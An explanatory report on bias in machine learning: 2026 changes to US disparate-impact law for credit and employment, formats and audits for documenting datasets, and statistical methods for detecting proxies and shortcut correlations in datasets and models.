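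The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed the rules for credit, effective 21 July 2026. Since 1977, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for lending. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted that statement and added that the Act does not provide for such a test. The CFPB reasons that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes but does not mention the effects of a lender's actions. The Fair Housing Act does contain the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which the Supreme Court read in 2015 as covering effects.

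The new rule still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if a lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on protected characteristics. It also still bars statistically validated credit scores from using any protected attribute as a variable except age, which must not count against elderly applicants.

The case is harder when a lender discovers that its postcode feature tracks race but keeps the feature because it predicts repayment. Knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has held since 1979 that intent requires acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. The lender would probably comply with the CFPB's rule, though a plaintiff could use the lender's knowledge as evidence of a hidden motive.

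The Office of Legal Counsel did something similar for employment in its opinion of 9 June 2026. It concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for effects without regard to likely intent. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The warehouse's postcode rule would easily pass at the second step, and the applicant would then have to prove that the early-shift question works equally well.

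### What is still in force

The Justice Department was too reassuring when it announced that businesses could use such tests without fear of violating Title VII simply because groups' results differ. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the law. Title VII still contains the 1991 legal test, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, also warns that the opinion cannot shield employers from liability.

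The credit rule is also open to challenge. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers practices that are discriminatory only in effect. One federal appeals court has held that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and state lending laws, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes.

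Some state rules are stricter than the federal ones. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes (US postcodes) as a proxy for a protected group. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

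In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known private suit over hiring software, Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software but doesn't do the hiring. In 2024, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. More than 15,000 people have joined.

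On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, that each employer configures the features differently, and that employers make the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

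The missing ages illustrate a wider problem with such claims. Title VII requires a plaintiff to connect a disparity to a particular practice, and the age statute raises similar questions of proof. Outsiders can't make that connection if nobody recorded the protected attribute or which applicants a feature scored.

### The dispute over effects-based liability

Opponents of disparate-impact liability say it encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results can protect itself by making the results equal, which may mean deciding by race. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment,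 because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost.

The Office goes further and considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if the motive is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer that dropped postcodes to narrow a gap could face a claim from people who would otherwise have made the shortlist. *Ricci* did not go that far. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. That is a good reason to compare candidate models before any of them scores a real applicant. Title VII clearly prohibits adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, so an employer couldn't add 40 points to one group's scores, as the university in the earlier example might.

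Supporters of disparate-impact liability reply that intent is hard to prove, especially when a program makes the decision. In the warehouse example, nobody chose postcodes because of race. Consumer groups and state attorneys general raised this problem with the CFPB, which received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. Opponents also objected that the CFPB had given no example of a lender using protected attributes to avoid liability. Some pointed out that a lender, unlike an employer with one vacancy, can approve one person without rejecting another. One comment supporting the proposal said there was no clear evidence that disparate-impact liability improves access to credit.

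For learned models, the supporters have the better argument about intent, because a rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination will miss a proxy that nobody noticed. The worry about quotas is more serious when an employer adjusts its results to reach a target than when a court compares two neutral rules, as in the warehouse case. The Supreme Court may still side with the opponents. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that a section of the Voting Rights Act applies only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although Congress had amended that section to cover results. The Office of Legal Counsel wants the same approach for Title VII.

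### One correlation, different answers

Suppose that, as at the warehouse, nobody chose a postcode feature because of ethnicity, but it disadvantages one ethnic group and an equally accurate alternative would do less harm. Its legal status still depends on where and how a company uses it.

| Use of the postcode | EU law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Probably indirect discrimination | Allowed under the CFPB's rule, unless a court rejects its reading of the Act |
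| Home loans | Probably indirect discrimination | Open to a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act |
| Hiring | Probably indirect discrimination | Open to a private claim under Title VII, though the EEOC is unlikely to bring one |

US law is sometimes broader than EU law. If the feature disadvantaged a religious group instead, the EU directives would cover hiring but not loans, although a member state's own law might cover both. The US credit statute covers religion, so a lender that deliberately used postcodes to avoid members of one faith would break federal law. A company that wants to use a model in all these settings can follow the strictest rule everywhere or train separate versions, but it has to know before training where the model will be used.

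## Documenting a dataset so that its biases can be found

The AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias is hard to meet if nobody recorded how the data was produced. People often reuse datasets for purposes the creators never planned, and a later user may have only the files. A register of family doctors' patients, for example, leaves out people who never signed up. Hospital staff knew that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and that a recorded heart rate of zero meant the rate was normal or hadn't been measured. Without documentation, a later user of the records would have to guess.

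### The questions in a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known format for documenting a dataset. (A first draft circulated in 2018, and a journal published the final version in 2021.) In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues want every dataset to have one too, with written answers to about 50 questions, grouped by the stages of the dataset's life.

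The first stage, motivation, covers why someone created the dataset, for whom, and who funded it. The answers can show that a label was made for another purpose. For example, insurance claims exist to get bills paid, so a builder who knows that a dataset consists of claims has reason to doubt that cost measures medical need.

The questions about composition are the most useful for finding sampling artefacts. The dataset's creators state whether it is a sample of a larger set, whether it is representative and how they checked, and what information is missing and why. If the data concern people, the creators also state which subpopulations the dataset identifies, how it identifies them, how they are distributed, and whether the dataset contains sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Later users need these answers to know whether they can compare groups by a protected attribute. How the dataset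 identifies a group matters because a program's guess at a person's race from a photograph may differ from the race that person would report.

The next two stages tend to reveal wrong assumptions about measurements. Under collection, the creators explain whether they observed each value directly, took it from people's own reports or inferred it, and whether they checked it. They also give the time frame, the sampling strategy, who collected the data and what they were paid. Under preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, they describe what they removed, how they treated missing values and whether they kept the raw data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends a datasheet for every training dataset, adds that the datasheet should explain what any filled-in values mean, which would have explained the zero heart rates.

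The creators list unsuitable tasks in the uses section, along with anything about the dataset's composition or collection that could lead to unfair treatment of a group, such as a suspected proxy. The distribution questions mostly concern licences and other restrictions. The maintenance questions cover corrections, updates and whether older versions will remain available, which a builder may need to know if a model gets worse after retraining on a new version.

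Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset creators read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. When they tested a draft with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the questions about law and ethics, which were grouped in one section, so the final version spreads them across the stages of the dataset's lifecycle. They also caution that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that a label has construct validity, though it may contain enough information to show that the label lacks it.

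### Other formats and what they add

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements (2018) describe language datasets, including the demographics of the speakers and annotators and the setting of the speech or text (Reid and Williams, *Right the Docs*, 2023). The information about annotators can help users find label bias. For example, if annotators who don't know African American Language label its ordinary expressions as abusive, the labels alone won't reveal the mistake, but a description of the annotators gives later users a reason to check.

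The Dataset Nutrition Label gives a summary of a dataset that people can read at a glance. Data Cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, focus on information that nobody could work out from the dataset itself. This focus is useful for finding bias because a program can't tell from a dataset why some rows are missing.

These formats are mostly prose, whereas Croissant is machine-readable, so a program can search many datasets for a particular field. According to *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), its current version has 10 core fields, such as name and licence, and 20 "responsible AI" fields, which include the period of collection, missing data, the method for filling gaps and known limitations. The dataset platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support Croissant, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for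 dataset submissions in 2026. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues object in *TEDI* (2025) that these fields rely on free text. A program can find the right field, but extracting a specific fact from it, such as whether people consented, is still laborious.

Some formats are for particular subjects. In *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, Siddik and Pandit (2024) expanded 18 fields based on Gebru and colleagues' questions to 55. Their additions include the likelihood of particular biases given the patients' demographics, and any bias mitigation already applied. Without the second, a builder who doesn't know that the data have been rebalanced might correct them twice. Siddik and Pandit overstate the gap they are filling, though. Their comparison shows the original datasheet as having no demographic information, although it has questions about subpopulations and their distribution. They also found no earlier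 format specific to healthcare, but *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) had already cited one for health datasets. Siddik and Pandit tested their format on hypothetical datasets because they couldn't find a real one with enough documentation.

*BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to bias-mitigation methods, algorithms for reducing unfair differences between groups. Each sheet describes what the method does, where in the training process it acts, how it defines fairness, what software it requires, the cases in which it has been tested, and details such as its version and licence. Defrance and colleagues had first checked the online documentation of 20 methods in five software toolkits. For three methods they could not find the definition of fairness, so a builder relying on the documentation could close the demographic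 parity gap when the aim was to close the equal opportunity gap. For 13, the documentation did not make clear whether the method could handle more than two groups.

### A datasheet for pooled chest X-rays

Suppose three hospitals pool 60,000 chest X-rays to train a network that detects lung disease. The answers below are invented, but they describe problems like those researchers have found in real image datasets.

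| Question | Draft answer | Unwanted correlation it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| How many images are there, and from where? | 20,000 from each hospital. The label "pneumonia" applies to 30% of images from hospital A and 2% of those from B and C. | Anything that identifies hospital A predicts pneumonia |
| What is the label, and how did you obtain it? | A program searched the radiologists' reports. At hospital A it also counted "possible pneumonia". | Hospital A's looser labelling looks like extra disease |
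| What equipment did you use? | Hospital A used portable scanners on its wards and another manufacturer's scanners in its emergency department. | Traces of the scanner identify the department, where disease rates differ |
| What information is missing? | We did not record chest drains. Most images of collapsed lungs date from after treatment began. | A drain predicts a collapsed lung |
| How did you process the images? | We shrank them all to one size. Hospital C's originals were twice as wide as the others. We kept the originals. | Faint traces of the original size identify hospital C |
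| Which subpopulations does the dataset identify? | Age and sex at all three hospitals, ethnicity only at B. Patients with pneumonia averaged 68 years, others 49. | Apparent age predicts pneumonia |

The last answer also warns that nobody can compare ethnic groups at hospitals A and C.

The first answer goes further than the datasheet requires, since none of the original questions directly covers how often each label occurs at each source. An answer of only "20,000 images from each of three hospitals" would be true but would omit the most serious problem. Anyone who pools data should therefore add a table of labels by source. A table of labels by group is also worth adding if the dataset identifies protected attributes. These answers show which correlations a network could exploit, but finding out whether it does requires a test.

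Real medical datasets seldom come with this much information. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, scored four public datasets, including the chest X-ray collection CheXpert. The datasets averaged 8% for provenance, such as who made each annotation and with what tool, and 25% for documentation of quality. The scores are low partly because the standard is new and expects machine-readable files inside the dataset. CheXpert does have a datasheet. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) analysed it in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, along with nine other datasheets and ten similar documents about models. They had looked for high-quality examples but still found repetition and uneven detail.

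### What dataset creators write down

The first large audits show how datasets were documented in about 2023. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository. They turned the datasheet questions into a checklist and marked each item as present or absent. Very few datasets had more than half of the items.

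| Information | Share of the 100 datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
| How the creators acquired the data | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

The creators explained how to use the data much better than they explained where it came from, which is what someone looking for bias needs to know. Rondina and colleagues read only each dataset's download page, so some of the missing information may be in a paper, but people who download the dataset may never read it.

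In the audit, all 50 datasets on OpenML and the UC Irvine repository included licence terms, but only 48% of those on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether the repository's own form asks for the information. A repository could therefore get more creators to describe their sampling simply by adding a field for it, although some may fill a compulsory field with empty phrases.

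Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, studied all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card, the site's form of documentation, with any text, but these datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards had text in every recommended section, but the section on biases, limitations and social impact made up just 2.1% of the cards' text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and found that 18% included the source of the data.

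More recent counts are mixed. Hutiri and colleagues studied the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. They gave credit for a whole category, such as consent, if the documentation covered any one item in it. Even so, they found almost nothing about consent or privacy for datasets scraped from the internet or derived from other datasets. But more than half of the datasets that researchers had collected directly from people came with some information about representation.

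Arda and colleagues looked at 602 papers that introduced datasets, most of them popular ones on Hugging Face. On average, the papers documented 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 90% described limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the period of collection or explained missing data. These results suggest that a general paragraph on limitations is now common, but that papers often omit the facts a reader would need to trace a sampling artefact. They don't prove that practice has improved since 2023, because papers and dataset cards are different documents and a language model filled in the fields for 500 of the papers without human review.

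### Whether a datasheet changes what people notice

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes an experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers, which Boyd also published as a paper in 2021. Each engineer received a sample of 171 photographs of faces and a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces on its security cameras and eventually recognise repeat offenders. Boyd deliberately skewed the sample, so that 89% of the people appeared to be white and 71% appeared to be male. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet that acknowledged this imbalance. Each engineer spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while planning what to do.

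Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 engineers without a datasheet. Four of the seven with a datasheet raised their first problem while reading it. One engineer without a datasheet knew about bias in face recognition but still judged the photographs "almost uniformly distributed".

These results are encouraging but weak. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a difference at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. The gap was smaller for unrepresentative training data, which five of 11 engineers raised unprompted, compared with four of 12. When Boyd later asked directly about legal or ethical problems, all but one of the engineers could name something. A short conversation before training might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does.

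The datasheet may have had more influence on what the engineers wanted to do next. All four engineers who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet. Boyd suggests that knowing where the data came from gave them the confidence to judge it unsuitable. Nobody studied these engineers on a real project, so whether datasheets lead to less biased models is still unknown.

### Why gaps remain

A dataset's creators can record only what they know. A hospital's staff might never think to mention the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, and few people would have suspected that resizing leaves traces of an image's source. Creators also can't foresee every use of their data. Documentation is most useful when it includes plain facts, such as scanner models and original image sizes, that someone else could later use to find a problem.

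Dataset creators have little incentive to write all this down. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet takes time and can expose an organisation to legal risk. The benefits go largely to other people. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, add that conferences enforce their documentation rules inconsistently, and that reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret what authors submit. They also say that dataset users seldom use datasheets. In Boyd's study, however, 10 of the 11 engineers who received a datasheet read at least part of it, though they had few other materials and several remarked on its length.

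Winata and colleagues propose scoring datasets on ten aspects of quality, including how people annotated the data and checked the results. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes attaching numerical measurements of bias to datasets. Scores make datasets easier to compare, but a dataset's creator could score well for describing a labelling procedure thoroughly even if the label measures the wrong thing.

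Nobody can describe billions of web documents one at a time, and as Gebru and colleagues note, builders who scrape data usually can't ask the writers about their demographics or consent. But builders can still document how they built the dataset. For each filter, they could report how much text it removed overall and from each dialect or group they can identify. They could also keep a random sample of the discarded text so that others can check what each filter removed, as researchers did for C4's blocklist.

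### Automated documentation

Hugging Face hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, too many to document by hand, so researchers are testing whether language models can do some of the work. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in the Croissant fields from dataset papers, and 22 annotators checked the results for 102 of the papers. The annotators judged the entry partly or wholly wrong in 16.6% of their ratings. Most of these errors were incomplete answers (43.0%) or information from the wrong part of the paper (19.5%). Only 9.7% of the errors were invented information, which is about 1.6% of all ratings. The true error rate may be higher, because people reviewing a plausible draft can miss what it leaves out.

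They then compared 24 systems on 88 of the papers. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1 overall and 0.687 on the responsible-AI fields. It left a responsible-AI field empty in only 2.4% of cases where the paper contained the information. Splitting the work among several steps or specialised agents raised that rate to between 10.9% and 14.8%. The overall score gives partial credit on the longer answers, which another language model graded, so it is not a simple accuracy rate. That model agreed with people's grades in 71.5% of a set that included extra difficult cases, and it was usually more lenient than people when the grades differed.

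People also struggle with the fields that require interpretation. Annotators agreed least about the publisher, because it could mean the host, the venue or the author's institution. They also had low agreement on preprocessing. Clearer definitions would help both people and models.

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because writing one is supposed to make creators reflect on their choices, and perhaps change them. That is a good objection to generating a datasheet for a new dataset and publishing it unread, but it has less force for an old dataset whose creators have moved on, where the realistic alternative is often no documentation. For a new dataset, a model could draft the routine fields and list the questions that the paper doesn't answer. In the papers that people checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no documented answer. A better model would not fill those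 gaps, so someone has to ask the people who collected the data.

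## Testing a dataset and a model for unwanted correlations

A builder may learn from documentation that most photographs of harmless moles in a collection came from one clinic, but only a test can show whether a model trained on those photographs recognises the clinic instead of the disease. It makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and need only the dataset, because their results suggest what to look for in the model.

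| Test, in working order | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Association between single features and labels | A dataset with recorded features | Combinations of features, unrecorded features, and whether a model uses any of them |
| Error by group | A trained model, and the group of each test example | Groups nobody named, and label errors that the training and test data share |
| Inputs changed in one respect | A suspected cue, and a way to change only that cue | Cues nobody suspected |
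| Data from a new site | Labelled data from a place that differs | Cues that work equally well in both places |
| Automatic search for unnamed patterns | A second model that describes the examples | Patterns the second model can't detect or put into words |

### Associations between features and labels

The simplest test compares how often a label occurs with and without a feature. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, *UNMASK* reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction". If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions (odds of 1 to 2), the odds for pairs with the word are 2.86 to 2, so about 59% of them are contradictions.

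A model can exploit such a correlation only if it can detect the attribute in its input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) therefore give every recorded attribute two scores in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a network can infer the attribute from the input. They scored the attributes recorded for 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

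| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height probably indicate which camera or clinic took the picture. The network could predict the original height even though the team cropped and resized all images to one resolution. A builder who checked only sex and skin colour would have found almost nothing. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that a model relying on a shortcut this strong could, in the worst case, lose about 0.2 in AUC if the correlation disappeared.

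They also scored doctors' notes labelled for stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. That doesn't rule out harm to a protected group, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

Testing many features produces false alarms. Suppose a builder tests 1,000 features, of which 50 really are associated with the label, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. About 48 of the other 950 will look associated by chance. If the test finds 40 of the real ones, more than half of its alarms are false. The strict threshold that Gardner and colleagues used prevents nearly all false alarms but misses weaker associations.

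*UNMASK* uses a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m features by p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least that strong by chance, and finds the largest rank i for which

pᵢ ≤ (i / m) × 5%

The builder flags every feature up to that rank. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the average share of false alarms among the flagged features at or below a chosen limit, here 5%. *UNMASK* then repeats the test on examples it had set aside and drops any association that does not recur.

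Testing features one at a time misses combinations, such as the word pairs that Schwartz and Stanovsky described, and there are too many combinations to test them all. A partial-input test can catch some combinations because its classifier takes whole sentences as input.

### Errors by group

After training a model, the builder can measure its error rate for each combination of label and suspected cue, as is done to find worst-group accuracy. A model that relies on which clinic a picture came from will do worst on groups where that cue is misleading, such as malignant lesions from a clinic that mostly sends pictures of harmless ones.

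Such groups are often small. If a model is right for 16 of 20 people, its measured accuracy is 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 2,000 people, the range would be 78% to 82%. Measured accuracy is even more misleading when we look for the worst of many small groups. One set of online comments that *UNMASK* uses has 16 groups, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities. If a model were truly 80% accurate in all 16 and each had only 20 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy would be 65% or less about three times in four.

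A small sample can also hide a real gap, and a builder may wrongly take the lack of a significant difference as proof of fairness. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend fixing a tolerance in advance and allowing three verdicts. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", and the builder needs to collect more data. For example, if the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the measured gap is 2 points with an interval from −10 to +14, the verdict is "insufficient information".

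The builder may not know who belongs to which group. EU law now allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data to look for bias, but many datasets don't include it, so auditors often infer race from names or addresses. Errors in this inference distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the groups are the same size, and a program assigns 80% of each group correctly. The approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% among people the program assigns to A, and 44% among those it assigns to B. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

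That calculation assumes the program's mistakes are unrelated to approval. If the program identifies members of group B mainly by their addresses in poor districts, where approvals are rarer, the estimate could exaggerate the gap instead. Huang and Hooker cite a proof that, when attributes are inferred, the data may not determine the true gap. A small sample of people who report their own race can therefore be more useful than a larger sample of people whose race is guessed.

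### Changing one thing in the input

Comparing groups can't separate the effect of a cue from the effects of other differences between the groups, and sometimes the group needed for the comparison has no examples. For instance, some pictures of skin lesions include coloured patches, stuck on the skin to calibrate the camera. If every patch in the data appears beside a benign lesion, there are no malignant examples with patches to test, but the builder can make some.

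*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions that a classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier then classified 74.9% of them as benign. Since only the patch had changed, this is direct evidence that the classifier used it.

Changing only one feature of a text is harder. For each feature that passed its earlier tests, *UNMASK* had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs to remove the feature but keep their meaning. A program checked that the feature was gone, and a second language model checked that the meaning was the same. *UNMASK* counted a feature as used if removing it significantly lowered the tested model's probability for the label associated with that feature.

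The test confirmed nine of ten features in BERT, a small language model from 2018, but only six in its successor RoBERTa. Both had trained on the same data, but RoBERTa did not use cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. In models that classify the sentiment of reviews, the test confirmed none of the features it examined. Finding an association in a dataset therefore does not show that a model trained on that dataset uses it.

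An edit may change more than intended, as when the tool for editing chest X-rays added enlarged hearts. If a sentence pair contains several suspected features, the usual method in *UNMASK* removes them all in one edit, so part of the effect credited to one feature may come from another.

### Why heatmaps are not enough

A heatmap shows which part of an image a model uses, but not what the model uses there. If it highlights a lesion, the model may be using the lesion's shape, its colour or the sharpness of the camera. A heatmap also can't single out cues that are spread across the whole image, such as traces of its original size.

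A person also has to recognise the cue in the highlighted area. Such explanations fail when nobody suspected the artefact beforehand or when it isn't visible, according to a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues cited in *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Even a correct highlight can be incomplete. In the pneumonia study, the metal token was only one of many clues to the hospital. A heatmap can suggest a cue, which the builder can then test by changing it.

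### Data from a new site

Testing a model at a new site doesn't require anyone to identify the cue first. The pneumonia network did worse in Indiana, and the test would have shown this even if no one had noticed the token. The labels at the new site need to be produced in the same way as the original ones, or a difference in labelling will look like a fault in the model.

When accuracy falls at a new site, the cause can be hard to identify because the patients, the equipment and the proportion of sick people may all have changed together. Training a second model on data from the new site can help narrow it down. If the second model also does badly there, the cases are probably harder. If it does well, the original model probably learned something that doesn't transfer, and the builder can look for it by repeating the earlier tests on the new data.

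Stable accuracy across two sites is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cue such as a chest drain may be common at both. The choice of site therefore matters more than the number of sites. One clinic that never uses calibration patches, or uses them for every lesion, tests a model's reliance on them better than five clinics that use them as the first clinic did.

### Searching for patterns nobody has named

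Two methods from 2026 use language models to suggest cues that a person might not think of. Xiang and colleagues trained a model to describe pictures in short phrases. It wrote 16 descriptions of each picture, and a second model, CLIP, scored how much better each description matched that picture than other pictures. "Small plant", for example, scores badly because it fits many pictures. The training rewarded the higher-scoring descriptions over ten rounds.

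The describing model had been trained only on wildlife photographs and was given no information about calibration patches. When Xiang and colleagues ran it on 29,967 skin images, it still produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". They used the relevant phrases to flag pictures with patches. Of the flagged pictures, 95.5% had patches (the precision), and the method flagged 83.4% of all the pictures that had them (the recall).

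They then removed the 6,463 flagged pictures and retrained the classifier. Inserting a patch now made it misclassify 59.9% of malignant lesions, down from 74.9%, so removing the pictures reduced the problem but left much of it in place. The two rates come from slightly different sets of lesions, because each includes only those that the classifier being tested got right before the patch was added.

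The search was less automatic than those figures suggest. Xiang and colleagues chose which phrases to filter on by ranking how well each one identified a collection already known to contain benign lesions with patches. A builder without that knowledge would have had to read through the phrases and suspect that the patches were a problem. The phrases make that easier, but the precision and recall don't measure how often a builder would succeed.

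SPELUNKA looks for associations in vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. It works in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection.
2. A language model extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall", and a program merges those that mean the same.
3. The model under test ranks the images for a query.
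4. The program compares how often each item appears among the top images and in the whole collection.

One model's top-ranked faces for the query "good" included a higher proportion of smiling faces than the collection as a whole. For the query "person", the same model overrepresented Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and Asian men by 16.9. Nobody had specified these groups in advance.

Parent and colleagues tested the method on a bias they had planted. They turned a random half of a set of television pictures grey, then searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, which would happen about once in a million tries if colour made no difference. In another test, they used 16 of the patterns found for each query to predict which images the model would rank in its top 5%, and reached an average AUC of 0.93. The patterns therefore help predict which images the model ranks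 highly, but that doesn't make them unwanted.

The captioning model makes mistakes too. Suppose it mentions a smile in 80% of the pictures that have one and 10% of those that don't. If 40% of the top pictures and 20% of the whole collection really show smiles, the captions will report 38% and 24%. In general,

reported difference = (0.8 − 0.1) × true difference

so the true difference of 20 points shrinks to 14, but its direction stays the same. This works only if the captioner errs equally often on the top pictures and the rest, which may not hold if it learned the same associations as the model under test.

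SPELUNKA calculates a 95% confidence interval for each item and reports the items whose interval excludes zero, usually also requiring a shift of at least 5 points. Parent and colleagues describe no correction for the number of items, so among 200 items with no real association, about ten would pass the interval test by chance. However, they checked their results for "person" on a second collection of faces, and 14 of 15 associations had the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. They caution that the method doesn't assess harm, so a person has to judge whether each association is acceptable.

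### Measuring the strength of proxies

When the suspected cue is a proxy for a protected attribute, the builder can measure the proxy's strength by training a classifier to predict the attribute from the other features. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the groups perfectly.

Features should be tested together because several weak predictors can combine into a strong one. A yes-or-no feature that matches a person's group 70% of the time predicts the group with an AUC of 0.70, while five independent features of this kind together give 0.90. A low AUC from a simple classifier doesn't prove that a more powerful model would find nothing. A high AUC shows that the attribute can be predicted, but not that a model uses it. For example, a classifier may predict race from chest X-rays even if a model trained on them for another task doesn't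 use race.

Insurance regulators have an interest in a different test, which compares two regressions on an insurer's prices. Let W be the suspected proxy and A the protected attribute:

price = a + φW + other permitted factors
price = a′ + φ′W + κA + other permitted factors

If adding A to the regression changes φ, W was acting as a proxy for part of A's association with the price. For example, suppose the price rises by $10 per unit of W before A is added and by $8 after. The relative shift is 2/10, or 20%.

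Huang and Hooker ran this test on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, and only the ZIP code changed. W was the area's record of insurance losses, and A was whether at least half the residents were not white. They flagged an insurer if the shift was statistically significant and exceeded 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

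The result depended on the formula for the standard errors. Standard practice treats the two estimates of φ as independent and adds their variances. But both regressions use the same prices, so the estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between them is much less uncertain than the standard formula implies. Standard errors corrected for this were 92% smaller on average. For one insurer with a shift of 22.2%, the test statistic rose from 1.07 to 12.59, against a threshold of 1.645. The test flagged none of the 34 insurers when it used the standard formula. With the corrected formula, all 34 shifts were significant and 16 were also above 10%.

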